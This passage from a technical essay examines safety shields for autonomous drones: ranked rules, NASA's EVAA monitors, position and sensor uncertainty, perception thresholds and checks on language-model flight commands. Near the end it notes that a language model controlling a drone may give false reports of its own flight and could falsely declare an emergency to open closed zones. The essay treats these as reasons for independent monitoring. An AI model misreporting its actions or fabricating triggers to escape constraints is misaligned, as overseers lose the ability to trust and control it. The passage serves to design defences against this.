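A designer could instead write the emergency into the geofence rule, using the "unless" format of SLEEC rules:

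```
IF a proposed landing place is inside a closed zone
THEN reject it
UNLESS power is failing
    AND every reachable place outside the zone has people on it
    IN WHICH CASE allow it
```

The shield now allows a landing on the apron and still vetoes the schoolyard and the road. Landing on the apron doesn't break any rule, because the rule includes an exception for it. The zone's owner can read the exception beforehand and object to it.

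An exception covers only the conflict its author foresaw. If a maintenance crew is working on the apron, the crew's safety rule forbids that landing too, and the shield again rejects every action. Ten rules can conflict in 45 different pairs, and each pair might need its own exception, while a single ranking of the rules settles them all. Exceptions seem best for the few likely conflicts that the people affected have agreed how to resolve.

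The trigger also needs protection. If a language model could declare a power failure, it could open any closed zone, so the shield should read the battery level itself.

### Asking a person, with a deadline

The shield could also refer the choice to an operator. At 5 m/s, the drone needs 20 seconds to descend into the schoolyard. Reaching the road takes about 25 seconds and the apron about 30, because the drone has to move sideways first. If the drone hovers while it waits for an answer, it can no longer reach the apron, which is the best option, after 10 seconds. It can no longer reach the road after 15 seconds or the schoolyard after 20.

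It is better for the drone to head for the apron immediately and let the operator redirect it while there is still time. This also works if the radio link is down. But the apron is then the software's default, so the designer still needs a rule ranking or an exception to justify it, even though the operator can override it.

Practical systems tend to divide the work this way. Ancel et al. (2024) describe NASA tests of small drones that assess risk in flight and carry out contingency plans either automatically or through the pilot. In a Flying article about ethical choices by self-flying aircraft, Jonathan Lovegren of the air-taxi company Wisk describes a ground operator who monitors and directs the flight while the aircraft makes immediate safety decisions.

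### An agent that ranks its plans

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (2016), Dennis, Fisher and colleagues built a software agent that chooses the most ethical plan available, and proved that it does so as far as its information allows. Their earlier paper on the same approach, *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, explains how the prototype, Ethan, works and tests it on three scenarios with an unmanned aircraft.

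In normal flight, Ethan uses stored plans that the designers assume to be ethical and to follow the rules of the air. It ranks plans only when no stored plan applies or when the plans it has tried aren't working. In those cases, a separate planner generates new plans and labels each one with the concerns it might violate, such as "do not collide with people".

Each concern has a context, such as landing or taxiing, and a rank, with higher numbers for more serious violations. Ethan first counts how many concerns each plan violates at the most serious rank and chooses the plan with the fewest. If plans tie, it compares them at the next rank down.

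Dennis and colleagues developed the scenarios with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. In the first, the aircraft's brakes fail as it lines up for take-off. In the second, it runs low on fuel and finds no safe landing site.

| Scenario | Plan | Concerns at risk, with rank | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake failure | Turn left | Own aircraft (1), runway lights (2) | Yes |
| Brake failure | Turn right | Own aircraft (1), a person (3) | |
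| Brake failure | Continue straight | Crewed aircraft (4) | |
| Low fuel | Field with power lines | Own aircraft (1), low-flying rule (2), objects on the ground (3), infrastructure (4) | |
| Low fuel | Field with people | Low-flying rule (2), people (5) | |
| Low fuel | Empty public road | Low-flying rule (2), infrastructure (4) | Yes |

The ranks are essential here. An agent that only counted violations would steer into the crewed aircraft, because that plan violates only one concern. In the low-fuel case, it would treat the field with people and the empty road as equally good.

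In the third scenario, another aircraft approaches head on. The rules of the air require a right turn, but the intruder keeps coming. Ethan then turns left, which breaks that rule. The intruder matches this too, so Ethan returns to base. Returning risks a collision with an aircraft, but the only option left, an emergency landing, risks the same collision and two lesser violations.

The printed code for the brake failure lists the ranks in the opposite order to the text, with the aircraft's own safety at 4 and the crewed aircraft at 1. Under the paper's definition, a drone using those numbers would fly straight into the crewed aircraft. This is probably a slip in the listing, because Dennis and colleagues report that the agent turned left. Still, it shows how easily someone could reverse a ranking. Nallur likewise points out that a single typo could invert a different robot's priorities.

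### What the proof covers

Dennis and colleagues verified the agent with model checking, in which software explores every sequence of events that a model allows. They used the intruder scenario, letting the intruder appear or disappear at any moment and each plan succeed or fail. They proved four properties, one for each concern, which together mean that if Ethan picks a plan that violates a concern, every other untried plan violates something at least as serious. Each proof took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

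This guarantee about the agent's logic is narrow because properties of this form don't test the tie-break. In the low-fuel scenario, an agent that chose the power lines over the road would also pass, because both plans put infrastructure at risk. Dennis and colleagues note that further, similar properties can establish that the agent always picks the most ethical option, but they leave open how well the method scales.

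The proof also assumes that the planner's labels are correct, and the prototype's developers wrote those labels by hand for each scenario. If a label is wrong, the choice will be wrong too, and the proof will still hold. Labels can also go out of date within seconds. Flying gives the example of a school bus that might suddenly appear on the road where the aircraft intends to land.

Nallur objects that the method assumes a single context that the designers foresaw. Dennis and colleagues concede this, and explain that if two contexts overlap, the agent may be unable to compare a concern from one with a concern from the other. Nallur also objects that only one plan could apply, but the planner returned three plans in each scenario.

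A more serious problem appears when the blood-delivery drone uses this ordering. Suppose its policy ranks harm to people first, entering a closed zone second and damage to property third.

| Landing place | Harm to people | Closed zone | Damage to property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apron | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Schoolyard | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Road | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The ordering correctly selects the apron. But if a maintenance crew is on the apron, landing there also risks harming people, and the ordering puts the schoolyard first. The schoolyard and the road tie on risk to people, but the road also puts cars at risk, so the drone would land among children to avoid damaging a car. This happens because Ethan records only whether a plan violates a concern, not how badly. A designer could split the first rule into several, for example by treating risk to a crowd as worse than risk to a few people, or could combine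 the ranking with an estimate of how many people each landing would endanger.

### NASA's competing monitors

The Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture (EVAA), which NASA developed with the FAA and the US Department of Defense, ranks hazards instead of plans. It extends run-time assurance from one safety monitor to many, with separate monitors for hazards such as terrain, other aircraft and airspace boundaries. Each monitor can request control of the aircraft. In Aviation Week's *Giving Autonomous Aircraft a Moral Compass* (2021), Mark Skoog, who led the work at NASA, explains that a single monitor covering every hazard would become as hard to certify as the AI system it was supposed to constrain.

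Separate monitors can call for opposite manoeuvres, so EVAA needs a way to choose between them. Each monitor calculates the consequence of being refused control, and a component called the Moral Compass gives control to the monitor with the highest consequence. A diagram in Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17* shows that the monitor passes on a type of manoeuvre along with its consequence, and another component translates the manoeuvre into commands for an ordinary autopilot.

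EVAA uses "rules of behavior" to determine how serious each consequence is. According to NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software*, human safety comes before property, and property comes before the mission. EVAA may let an unmanned aircraft be destroyed to avoid hitting a crewed one.

Suppose the blood-delivery drone's rules score injury to people at 100, entering the closed zone at 10 and a failed delivery at 1. As the drone moves towards the apron, the geofence monitor sends a control request with a score of 10. The monitor that protects people on the ground outputs a score of 100, because turning back would mean landing among them, so it keeps control and the drone enters the zone.

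A system that followed only the winning monitor could break lower-priority rules needlessly. For example, the people monitor might fly the drone into the zone even though an empty field outside it was just as close. Skoog's *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration* describes a later design that includes a list of non-viable manoeuvres sorted by consequence, which looks like a way to prevent this.

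NASA began flying the first version of EVAA on a small drone in May 2017. Skoog's slides show control passing successfully in flight between the monitors for waypoints, the geofence and ground collision, on a course with a 600-foot obstacle and a no-fly zone. The slides don't include a success rate.

The team planned to fly a fuller version on a 120-pound drone, but most of the testing moved to simulators because of the pandemic. *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021), NASA's report on the project, states that EVAA resolved conflicts between simultaneous hazards in ways that could exceed human abilities. NASA also reports that its forced-landing system was at least as safe as a human pilot flying by sight in rural and wilderness areas. That is encouraging, but empty land is much easier to find in those areas than beside a city school.

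EVAA later flew on two Sikorsky helicopters from March 2022 to October 2023. *Integration of Automated Systems Test Campaign NC-IAS* (Baccheschi, Eng and colleagues, 2024) describes staged encounters between the helicopters in which EVAA hosted software for route planning and collision avoidance. The flights are good evidence that the architecture works on different aircraft, though the campaign wasn't designed to test moral priorities.

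Skoog now leads a company that is building a successor with the defence firm Shield AI. Logan (2025) reports in *Resilient Shield* that, during a flight in November 2025, the aircraft was between terrain and traffic on its right, and the software turned it left and made it climb. This one manoeuvre avoided both hazards, so neither monitor had to be overridden. The case of the three landing places is harder because every choice breaks a rule.

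### Learning the ranking from corrections

In Ethan and EVAA, people write the ranking down. Lisa Dargasz's 2025 master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, describes an agent that instead learns the ranking from a "moral judge", such as a group of people with a stake in the system.

The agent stores its reasons as default rules, each linking a fact to an obligation. In the bridge world, one rule links "someone is in the water" to a duty to rescue that person, and another links "someone is on the bridge" to a duty not to push that person in. When the agent can't meet both duties, the higher-ranked one applies. A shield can enforce the duty not to push, while the agent uses a separately trained network to carry out the rescue.

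At first the agent may have no rule about drowning, so it walks past someone who is drowning. The judge tells it that the person in the water was a reason to attempt a rescue, and the agent adds the rule. The agent can learn priorities the same way, when the judge corrects its choice between two conflicting duties.

For the drone, a shield could apply such reasons from the highest rank down, keeping each one only if some action still satisfies it and everything above it:

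1. Power is failing, so land now. All three places remain.
2. Children are in the schoolyard, so don't land there. The apron and the road remain.
3. Drivers are on the road, so don't land there. The apron remains.
4. The apron is in a closed zone, so don't land there. Nothing would remain, so the shield sets this reason aside.

The drone lands on the apron, and the shield can report exactly which reason it set aside and why.

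Dargasz tested the agent in simulated bridge worlds, including a larger one and some with random events. The agent learned its reasons from feedback and then followed the duties it inferred. Dargasz also compared it with a method that builds ethical behaviour into the reward. The work is a promising proof of concept, but the judge was a program following fixed rules, so the agent recovered priorities that someone had already coded. Human judges might contradict each other, or correct the same case differently on different days.

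Learning from corrections also requires the drone to make mistakes. Some mistakes, such as landing in a schoolyard, are too dangerous to allow in the real world, so the drone would have to train in simulation.

Dargasz's example of a good outcome involves an agent that ranks rescue above the duty not to push, and so may knock someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person. The thesis calls this reasoning "arguably" sound. The example is uncomfortable because people in the water in this world drown unless the agent saves them, so a sensible-sounding priority lets the agent put a second person at risk of drowning.

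### Whether a hard constraint can yield

One side of the dispute holds that a constraint that yields in emergencies isn't hard. Nallur describes the advantage of a constraint as mathematical certainty that the system will never reach a particular state. With a ranked geofence, a refinery owner no longer has that certainty about the drone entering the site, and a faulty battery sensor could let it in. Dennis and colleagues call their ethical concerns "soft constraints" because the agent may violate them under certain conditions.

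The other side argues that an unranked set of absolute rules can't guide a drone when every available action breaks one of them. The outcome then depends on wind and battery charge, because the shield's designers haven't specified what the drone should do. The ethical governor could always hold fire, but a drone that is losing power has to land somewhere.

The second side is right about the emergency, but the constraint can stay mostly hard. With a ranked geofence, the shield still vetoes any shortcut the proposer offers through the zone, whether it would save a minute or an hour. The drone may break the geofence only when it can't otherwise keep a more serious rule. The promise to the refinery's owner becomes "the drone will enter only if its power is failing and every place it can reach outside endangers people". That is weaker than "never", but engineers can test it. The first side's worry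 about faulty sensors remains a good reason to require two independent signs of a power failure.

NASA's ranking puts the mission last, but a patient may die if the blood isn't delivered. If the designer counts that death as harm to people, then taking the shortcut protects someone, and the ranking lets the drone cross the geofence even in ordinary flight. To prevent this, the ranking would have to count only harm that the drone causes directly, such as hitting someone. This may be a sensible limit for a machine that knows little about the patient, but it is a moral position that many people would dispute.

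Some engineers reject the premise that an aircraft will have to choose between harmful actions. Luuk van Dijk, who founded a company that makes flight control systems, tells Flying that an aircraft shouldn't have to pick a victim at each landing and should have a plan ready before anything fails. For the blood-delivery drone, the shield could veto any route that goes too far from an empty landing place. The drone has 40 seconds of backup power and needs 20 of them to descend, so it can cover about 320 metres from a hover. Every point on the route would need an empty landing place within that distance.

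Planning routes so that a safe landing place is always within reach is probably the best remedy, because it removes most of these dilemmas before take-off. But it may rule out many routes through a dense city, and it fails if a parked lorry blocks the landing place. A drone would still need a ranking of its rules for such cases, but far less often.

### Who makes the judgement

Another objection is that ranking doesn't solve the moral problem and only moves it to the designer. That is an accurate description. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their agent chooses its actions autonomously but not its ethical policy. Skoog stresses in Aviation Week that EVAA doesn't set the weights, and that they should come from a regulator or whoever has authority over the place where the aircraft flies.

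It is less convincing as a reason not to rank the rules. A designer who leaves them unranked has also made a choice, and in this case the drone comes down on the schoolyard as a result. Making the judgement before the flight also lets people read the ranking, argue about it and change it, which nobody can do in the last 40 seconds. It helps if the designer doesn't make the judgement alone. *Formal Raising* (2026) proposes a configurable order of priorities, with explanations of how the system resolved each conflict, so that others can examine it.

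A stronger form of the objection is that people may not understand what they have approved. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe programming a smart home with the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic theology under which a bad consequence may not be the means to a good one. In a fire at night, the home was supposed to turn on the lights and evacuate people. Getting everyone to safety was worth 10 points, and having the lights on lost 1 point for the electricity. Because people needed the lights to find their way out, this minor bad consequence was a means to their escape, so the software ruled out the evacuation.

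Under the same doctrine, the shield would reject the blood-delivery drone's best option, the apron, because entering the closed zone is a bad consequence and is also the means by which the drone avoids the people outside.

Each statement in the smart home's model looked reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have missed the problem. The researchers who built the model couldn't agree on how to fix the problem. They conclude that designers need to check the system's choices in specific scenarios as well as get approval from the people affected. For an aircraft that must land, they listed four possible sites and model-checked every combination. This confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on a public road only if no empty field was available.

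A test like this would catch the ordering that prefers the schoolyard to the road if it included a case with a crew on the apron. Testing matters even more when the ranking can change after approval. EVAA is meant to load local rules as an aircraft flies from open country into a city, and a reason-based agent changes its priorities with each correction. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a system that learns its users' values could repeat a standard set of scenarios after each change and flag any result that conflicts with ordinary ethics. For a drone, it makes sense to run these scenarios before the new ranking takes effect and keep the old one in force until a person has reviewed any flagged results.

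## Wrong positions and uncertain sightings

A shield can only test a rule against the aircraft's estimate of its own position and surroundings, so a correct rule gives the wrong result when that estimate is wrong. For example, stopping the propellers after landing is a sensible rule, but it depends on detecting the landing correctly. In December 2024, Amazon was testing new software on its MK30 delivery drone in Oregon when one drone cut power to its propellers about 217 feet (66 metres) up. Four minutes later, a second did the same at 183 feet. According to Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), faulty readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, made the software register a landing.

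Accounts of the sensor fault differ. Claims Journal reports that a software update had made the sensors easier for rain to confuse, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* says investigators found no rain in the area that day. The accident record in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* lists the probable cause as an improper altitude indication from a recent software update. A shield that read the same altitude would have approved the shutdown, so it would have needed an independent measure of height, such as air pressure, to veto it. Amazon's previous model carried a backup sensor that the MK30 lacks.

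### Widening the geofence

If the true position is always within *e* metres of the estimate, a drone that appears to be *d* metres from a boundary may be only *d* − *e* metres away. The shield should use this smaller distance in every test. The blood-delivery drone needs 60 metres to fly at 20 m/s for another second and then stop, so with a position error of up to 5 metres, its estimated distance must be at least 65 metres.

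Errors in speed and timing also matter. If the true speed may exceed the estimate *v* by *δ*, and the estimate is *τ* seconds old, the condition for holding speed for another *t* seconds becomes

*d* ≥ *e* + (*v* + *δ*)(*t* + *τ*) + (*v* + *δ*)²/(2*a*)

With *e* = 5 metres, *δ* = 1 m/s and *τ* = 0.2 seconds, the blood-delivery drone needs about 74 metres instead of 60. The speed error and the position error each account for about 5 of the extra 14 metres.

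The margin in Dronedesk's *Drone flight geography calculator*, which follows a guide from the German aviation authority, includes an allowance for position and map errors, as FOCA's does. The allowance is the sum of the satellite-navigation error, the error in holding position and the map error. If these are 3, 3 and 1 metres, the allowance is 7 metres, which is enough even if all three errors push the drone towards the boundary. If the errors are independent, an engineer could instead take the square root of the sum of their squares, which is 4.4 metres, but the plain sum suits a hard constraint better because an unlucky combination of errors could exceed 4.4 metres.

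A wider margin also closes legal routes. A 100-metre gap between two closed zones shrinks to 90 metres if *e* is 5, and disappears if *e* is 50. Errors of that size are realistic in cities, because satellite signals bounce off buildings. Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*, put the resulting position errors at more than tens of metres. If a designer picks a small *e* to keep such a gap open, the shield's guarantee fails between tall buildings.

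### Jamming, false signals and old maps

Jamming drowns out navigation signals. *Military jamming disrupted a medical plane's GPS system before it crashed* (Funk, 2026) reports that the US military was jamming GPS around a New Mexico airport when a medical plane crashed nearby in May 2026, killing four people. Investigators haven't determined the cause of the crash. Pilots had received a warning about the jamming, and experts told Funk that the crew should have been able to land visually or with ground-based navigation aids.

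A drone that loses its positioning signal also needs an alternative, but it can at least detect the loss. The shield can widen its margin as the position estimate gets worse. If the drone's speed estimate is off by up to 1 m/s, *e* grows by a metre every second, so after 30 seconds without a signal the margin is 30 metres wider. The shield should start a landing before the drone's estimate of where the landing place is becomes too poor to use.

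Spoofing, or sending false navigation signals, is harder to handle because the receiver still outputs a plausible position. During Jammertest, an annual Norwegian exercise, organisers fed a helicopter's GPS a false track out to sea for 40 minutes, according to TechSpot's *Norway spent 40 minutes convincing a helicopter's GPS it was flying* (2026). No reasonable margin covers an error like that, so the shield would have to compare the satellite position with something the attacker doesn't control, such as motion sensors or a camera view of known landmarks.

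A drone that knows its position accurately can still hit an obstacle if its map is out of date. According to the accident record in NTSB Reports (2025), an independent archive, two MK30 drones hit the same crane in Arizona on 1 October 2025. Amazon's ground crew had scanned the area for obstacles at about 06:58 and found none. Workers raised the crane between 07:30 and 08:00. The first drone struck it at 09:49 and the second at about 09:58.

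The crew normally scanned twice a day, so an obstacle could stand for hours before anyone added it to the map. The second drone left the delivery centre more than six minutes after the first collision. A rule that closed a route as soon as a drone stopped responding on it would probably have kept the second drone on the ground, even without any information about the crane.

A drone can correctly detect a hazard and still crash if the shield doesn't check the drone's response against everything else nearby. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes a test of the MK30's emergency landing. Amazon staff placed a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the MK30. The MK30 detected the drone and descended, as intended, but hit the cart. It then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed.

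### Correcting the action or the input

When positions are uncertain, the shield can test the proposed action against the worst case, or the software can give the worst case to the proposer before it chooses an action. Zongo and Wei compared these two approaches in simulated drone traffic.

Each episode had about 65 drones, modelled on the MK30 with a cruising speed of 20 m/s, on crossing and merging routes that they couldn't leave. Once a second, a learned policy on each drone slowed it down, held its speed or sped it up, in steps of about 2.6 m/s. Zongo and Wei had trained this policy with accurate navigation. They counted a near mid-air collision whenever two drones came within 100 metres of each other, so most of these events would not have been physical collisions.

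They then corrupted the positions and speeds that the policy received. If *s* is the true state, the policy received

*o* = (1 − *R*)*s* + *Rξ*

where *R* is the severity of the fault, from 0 to 1, and *ξ* is a false state that can differ from the truth by up to 60 metres along each axis and 2 m/s in speed. An imagined adversary chose *ξ* to hide danger, making drones look farther apart than they were or making converging drones seem to separate.

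Both filters begin by assuming a maximum severity, *R*max, and working out the most dangerous traffic that could have produced the observed positions. With *R*max = 0.7, each position may be wrong by up to 42 metres along an axis. Two drones that appear to be 180 metres apart on an east-west line may therefore be only 96 metres apart, which is too close.

The action filter tests each of the three speed choices in this worst case and overrides the policy if its choice fails. It uses the barrier function

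*h* = |*r*|² − 100² + *α*(*r·v*)

where *r* is the position of one drone relative to the other and *v* is its relative velocity. The last term is negative when the drones are approaching, and *α* determines how much weight it gets. To pass, a choice must keep *h* from falling by more than a fifth in the next second. The filter substitutes the passing choice closest to the policy's own or, if none passes, the one that breaks the condition least.

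The input filter replaces the observed positions and speeds with the worst-case ones before the policy chooses an action. The drone then carries out whatever the policy chooses, and the filter doesn't test that choice.

Zongo and Wei ran 100 episodes for each setting. The table gives near mid-air collisions per episode for the input filter with *R*max = 0.7.

| Severity of the navigation fault, *R* | No filter | Input filter |
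|---|---|---|
| 0 (sound navigation) | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |
| Mean over all levels tested | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The input filter cut the average by about 90%, and the average minimum separation rose from 250 to 375 metres. The filter still helped a lot at *R* = 1, where the true error could exceed the assumed 42 metres.

The action filter produced no measurable gain for any value of *R*max. With *R*max = 1 and nearly sound navigation, it overrode almost every decision and still didn't make the traffic safer. At least one of the three choices nearly always passed the filter, so a lack of permitted actions doesn't explain the result.

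When navigation was working properly, the input filter raised the number of near collisions in 100 episodes from two to eight. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in nine. The rise is probably real, since a policy that reacts to nonexistent conflicts can cause real ones, and the most cautious setting also did worse than no filter under these conditions. A designer could turn the filter on only when the receiver detects poor signals, but this would fail against a spoofer whose signals look good.

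### Why the vetoes did not help

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to timescale. The barrier condition checks one second ahead, while the policy has learned manoeuvres that take many seconds to work, so an override can interrupt a manoeuvre halfway.

Their formula shows how this can happen even with perfect navigation. Suppose two drones approach a crossing at right angles, both at 20 m/s. The first is 200 metres from the crossing, and the second is 300 metres from it and holds its speed. With *α* = 5 seconds, *h* is now 70,000, so it must be at least 56,000 a second later.

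| First drone's choice | *h* after one second | Verdict | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up for two seconds, then hold | 51,900 | Veto | 109 m |
| Hold speed | 54,800 | Veto | 71 m |
| Slow to the minimum of 7.5 m/s | 57,800 | Allow | 59 m |

Speeding up is the only choice that keeps the drones 100 metres apart, because the first drone then clears the crossing before the second arrives. But speeding up closes the gap faster at first, so the filter vetoes it and forces the drone to slow down, which leads to the closest encounter of the three choices. A policy trained on thousands of crossings can learn to speed up and cross first.

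The experiments fit this explanation. Giving more weight to the closing speed made the action filter worse, and with *α* = 20 seconds it did worse than no filter. The same change made almost no difference to the input filter.

Zongo and Wei's result applies to action filters like theirs, which used a hand-designed barrier added after training and could choose only among three coarse speed changes. They cite other work that got better results by training the barrier and the policy together. They didn't test a shield that simulates a complete fallback manoeuvre, which would look further ahead than one second, and they didn't measure how much the input filter delays traffic. They also assumed accurate headings, and an attacker who could falsify those might make a head-on encounter look like a crossing.

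The action filter still has one advantage because its guarantee doesn't depend on the policy. If position errors stay within the assumed bound, the other aircraft moves as predicted, and at least one action passes the filter, the barrier condition holds whatever the policy proposes. The input filter has no such guarantee because it works only if the policy responds sensibly to the danger in its input. A faulty or newly retrained policy could still steer the drone into the conflict.

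For a hard constraint such as a no-fly zone, this is a strong reason to keep the veto. A designer could still use both, giving the proposer worst-case positions so that it avoids trouble early and placing a shield after it to catch its mistakes. Zongo and Wei didn't test this combination, and their results suggest that the shield would need to look more than one second ahead.

### When a rule depends on recognising people

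Engineers can often estimate a bound on a drone's position error and add a few metres to a boundary to allow for it. That margin doesn't help if the camera system misses people below. The system can usually output a probability that people are present, and the designer has to decide how high it must be before the shield acts.

Let *p* be the probability that the rule applies, for instance because people are below the route. Let *B* be the cost of a wrong block and *V* the cost of a violation. If the shield vetoes the action, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*B*. If it allows the action, the expected cost is *pV*. A veto is the cheaper choice when

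*pV* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which means *p* > *B*/(*B* + *V*)

The threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad, 10% if a violation is 9 times as bad as the other mistake, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

Suppose the blood-delivery drone's designer sets *B* at 1 and *V* at 199, which gives a threshold of 0.5%. The camera system reports people 90% of the time when they are present and 5% of the time when nobody is there. Bayes' rule combines these rates with the probability that people were there before the camera looked to give the probability after looking.

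| Place | Chance of people before looking | If the camera reports people | If the camera reports nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote field | 1% | 15%, so veto | 0.1%, so allow |
| Public park | 10% | 67%, so veto | 1.2%, so veto |

Over the field, the shield should act on a detection of people even though 85% of such detections are wrong. Over the park, it should veto the route even when the camera detects nobody, because the camera misses people one time in ten when they are present. The drone would need a second look from another angle, or a better camera, before it could cross the park.

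This arithmetic fits poorly with a hard constraint. If no gain could outweigh a violation, *V* would be infinite and the threshold would be zero. Recognition software almost never outputs a probability of exactly zero, so the shield would block every flight. The rule can stay absolute once the shield has established that people are present, but somebody has to weigh the possible gains and harms to decide how much evidence is enough.

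The designer should therefore fix *B* before the flight. If the proposer could raise *B* from 1 to 10 by labelling a delivery urgent, the threshold would rise to 4.8%, and the drone could cross the park whenever the camera detected nobody. The test would then depend on the time saved, which it is supposed to ignore.

### Uncertain probabilities

The camera's error rates are estimates. If it found people in 90 of 100 test images, its true detection rate could plausibly be from 82% to 95%. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) build a shield around such ranges in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. The shield tracks every probability consistent with the observations so far and allows an action only if the lowest probability that the action is safe is at least *β*. Setting *β* = *V*/(*B* + *V*) gives the same kind of threshold as before.

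In the paper's worked example, the system initially assigns a probability of 40% to 60% to being in the state where an action is safe. After an observation that supports that state, the probability could be anywhere from 54% to 87%, because the error rates are uncertain. A shield with *β* = 0.6 blocks the action, although most of the range is above 60%.

Scarbro and Mangal compared this with a shield that uses a single best estimate. The test tasks included keeping an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway and crossing a grid without hitting obstacles. They ran 200 simulations per setting and, for each shield, picked the threshold that gave the fewest failures. They counted a run as stuck when the shield blocked every action.

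| Task | Shield | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiway | Best estimate | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| Taxiway | Range of estimates | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
| Obstacle grid | Best estimate | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Obstacle grid | Range of estimates | 6% | 80% | 14% |

Using the whole range prevented some failures on both tasks, but on the grid it left four runs in five stuck. The grid's sensor has only three possible readings for 50 states, so the shield can rarely rule out an obstacle. An aircraft that gets stuck on a taxiway can at least stand still. On a pole-balancing task where the readings nearly identified the state, all the shields did about equally well. Better sensors seem to help more than a more sophisticated shield.

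Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) found the same trade-off with another method in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. Their perception system outputs a set of possible states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and the shield allows an action only if it is safe in all of them. Raising that probability from 95% to 99.5% makes the sets larger, which reduces failures but leaves the system stuck more often. The probability also assumes that the images in use resemble those used for calibration, so a camera calibrated in summer may not achieve it in snow.

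A threshold that is strict for one decision can be weak over a whole flight. Scarbro and Mangal prove that if every allowed action is safe with probability at least *β*, and safe actions never lead out of the safe states, the chance of staying safe for *H* steps is at least *β* to the power *H*. With *β* = 0.95 and 20 steps, this lower bound is 36%. The blood-delivery drone's threshold of 0.5% gives *β* = 0.995, which guarantees a 22% chance of staying safe over a five-minute flight with a check every second.

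The real figure would be much higher, because the risk along most of the route would be far below the threshold. But to guarantee 99% for the whole flight, a designer would need a threshold of about 0.003% per check, and no camera in this example comes close to that. Planning a route over places where people rarely go would help more than tightening the threshold.

### A governor with a graded risk score

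Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, apply a threshold to ethical risk in general. They trained a small language model on short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. Given the description of a robot's task, it outputs a probability *p* that the task is unsafe. The governor then calculates a risk score:

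*E* = 0.6*p* + 0.2(1 − *m*) + 0.2*s*

Here *m* is the larger of the two probabilities, safe or unsafe, and *s* is their variance. If *E* is below a threshold, the robot carries out the task. Otherwise the governor overrides it and moves the robot to a safe pose.

The second term is meant to add caution when the model is unsure. With only two labels, however, *m* and *s* depend entirely on *p*, and *E* always rises when *p* rises. Any threshold on *E* is therefore equivalent to a single threshold on *p*. For example, a score of 0.4 always means a probability of 50%. The extra terms don't change which tasks the governor can separate, and they make it harder to derive the threshold from how bad each of the two mistakes would be. The paper gives no value for the threshold.

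The model classified about 73% of 2,782 test descriptions correctly. It missed 419 of the 1,285 unsafe ones, or about a third, and wrongly flagged 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones. These counts presumably use a cut-off of 50%, which is right only if a violation is no worse than a wrong block. A lower cut-off would miss fewer unsafe tasks but block more acceptable ones. The model also overfitted, since its error on new descriptions grew during training while its error on the training data shrank.

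Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut tested the governor on a simulated robot arm, again using written task descriptions. They report that tasks with potential for physical harm consistently received high scores and triggered the safe pose. This is weak evidence for drones, because a drone in flight can't freeze in a safe pose as an arm can. The governor's only input is also a sentence, so "Deliver blood to the hospital" would get the same score whether the route crossed an empty field or a full schoolyard.

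## Filtering commands from language models

A language model can turn a request such as "take this blood to the nearest hospital" into flight commands without anyone programming the route. It gives these commands as words or as tool calls, which are requests to run a named function such as "take off" or "fly to this point". Seconds can pass between commands, and the same request may produce different commands at different times. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* gives an example from a search for a cyclist on a red bike. The researchers asked a model twice whether a damaged blue bike was relevant, and it answered yes once and no once.

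A language model's report of its own flight may also be false. The shield therefore can't rely on the model's timing, consistency or account of events.

### Turning words into something testable

A shield can compare "fly to these coordinates" directly with a geofence, but "veer left" doesn't specify an exact direction. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE-LLM*, treat such a command as a range of directions around a central one. Their software predicts where the drone would end up for every direction in the range and calculates

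*h* = (smallest distance from a predicted position to the surface of an obstacle) − (safety margin)

If *h* is negative, the command counts as hazardous and a separate avoidance controller takes over. Suppose a command would send the drone 20 metres, with a safety margin of 3 metres, and a tree with a radius of 5 metres stands 20 metres away, 40 degrees to one side of the commanded direction. If the command allows a deviation of 10 degrees, *h* is 2.4 metres and the command passes. If it allows 30 degrees, *h* is −4.5 metres and the command fails, because a vaguer command needs more free space.

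Zhao and colleagues tested this in a simulated chase, in which one drone had to intercept another among obstacles. In some runs, the software also retrieved tactical advice for the model.

| Safety check | Tactical advice | Successful interceptions | Episodes with no unsafe step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 80% | 85% |
| Yes | No | 55% | 90% |
| No | Yes | 70% | 45% |
| No | No | 50% | 60% |

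The advice made the model better at the task but also more aggressive, and the check removed most of the added danger. The paper proves that the check is sound, but 15% of episodes with both the advice and the check still included an unsafe step. The proof evidently doesn't cover everything that happens between the command and the motors, such as the avoidance controller, which is itself a language model.

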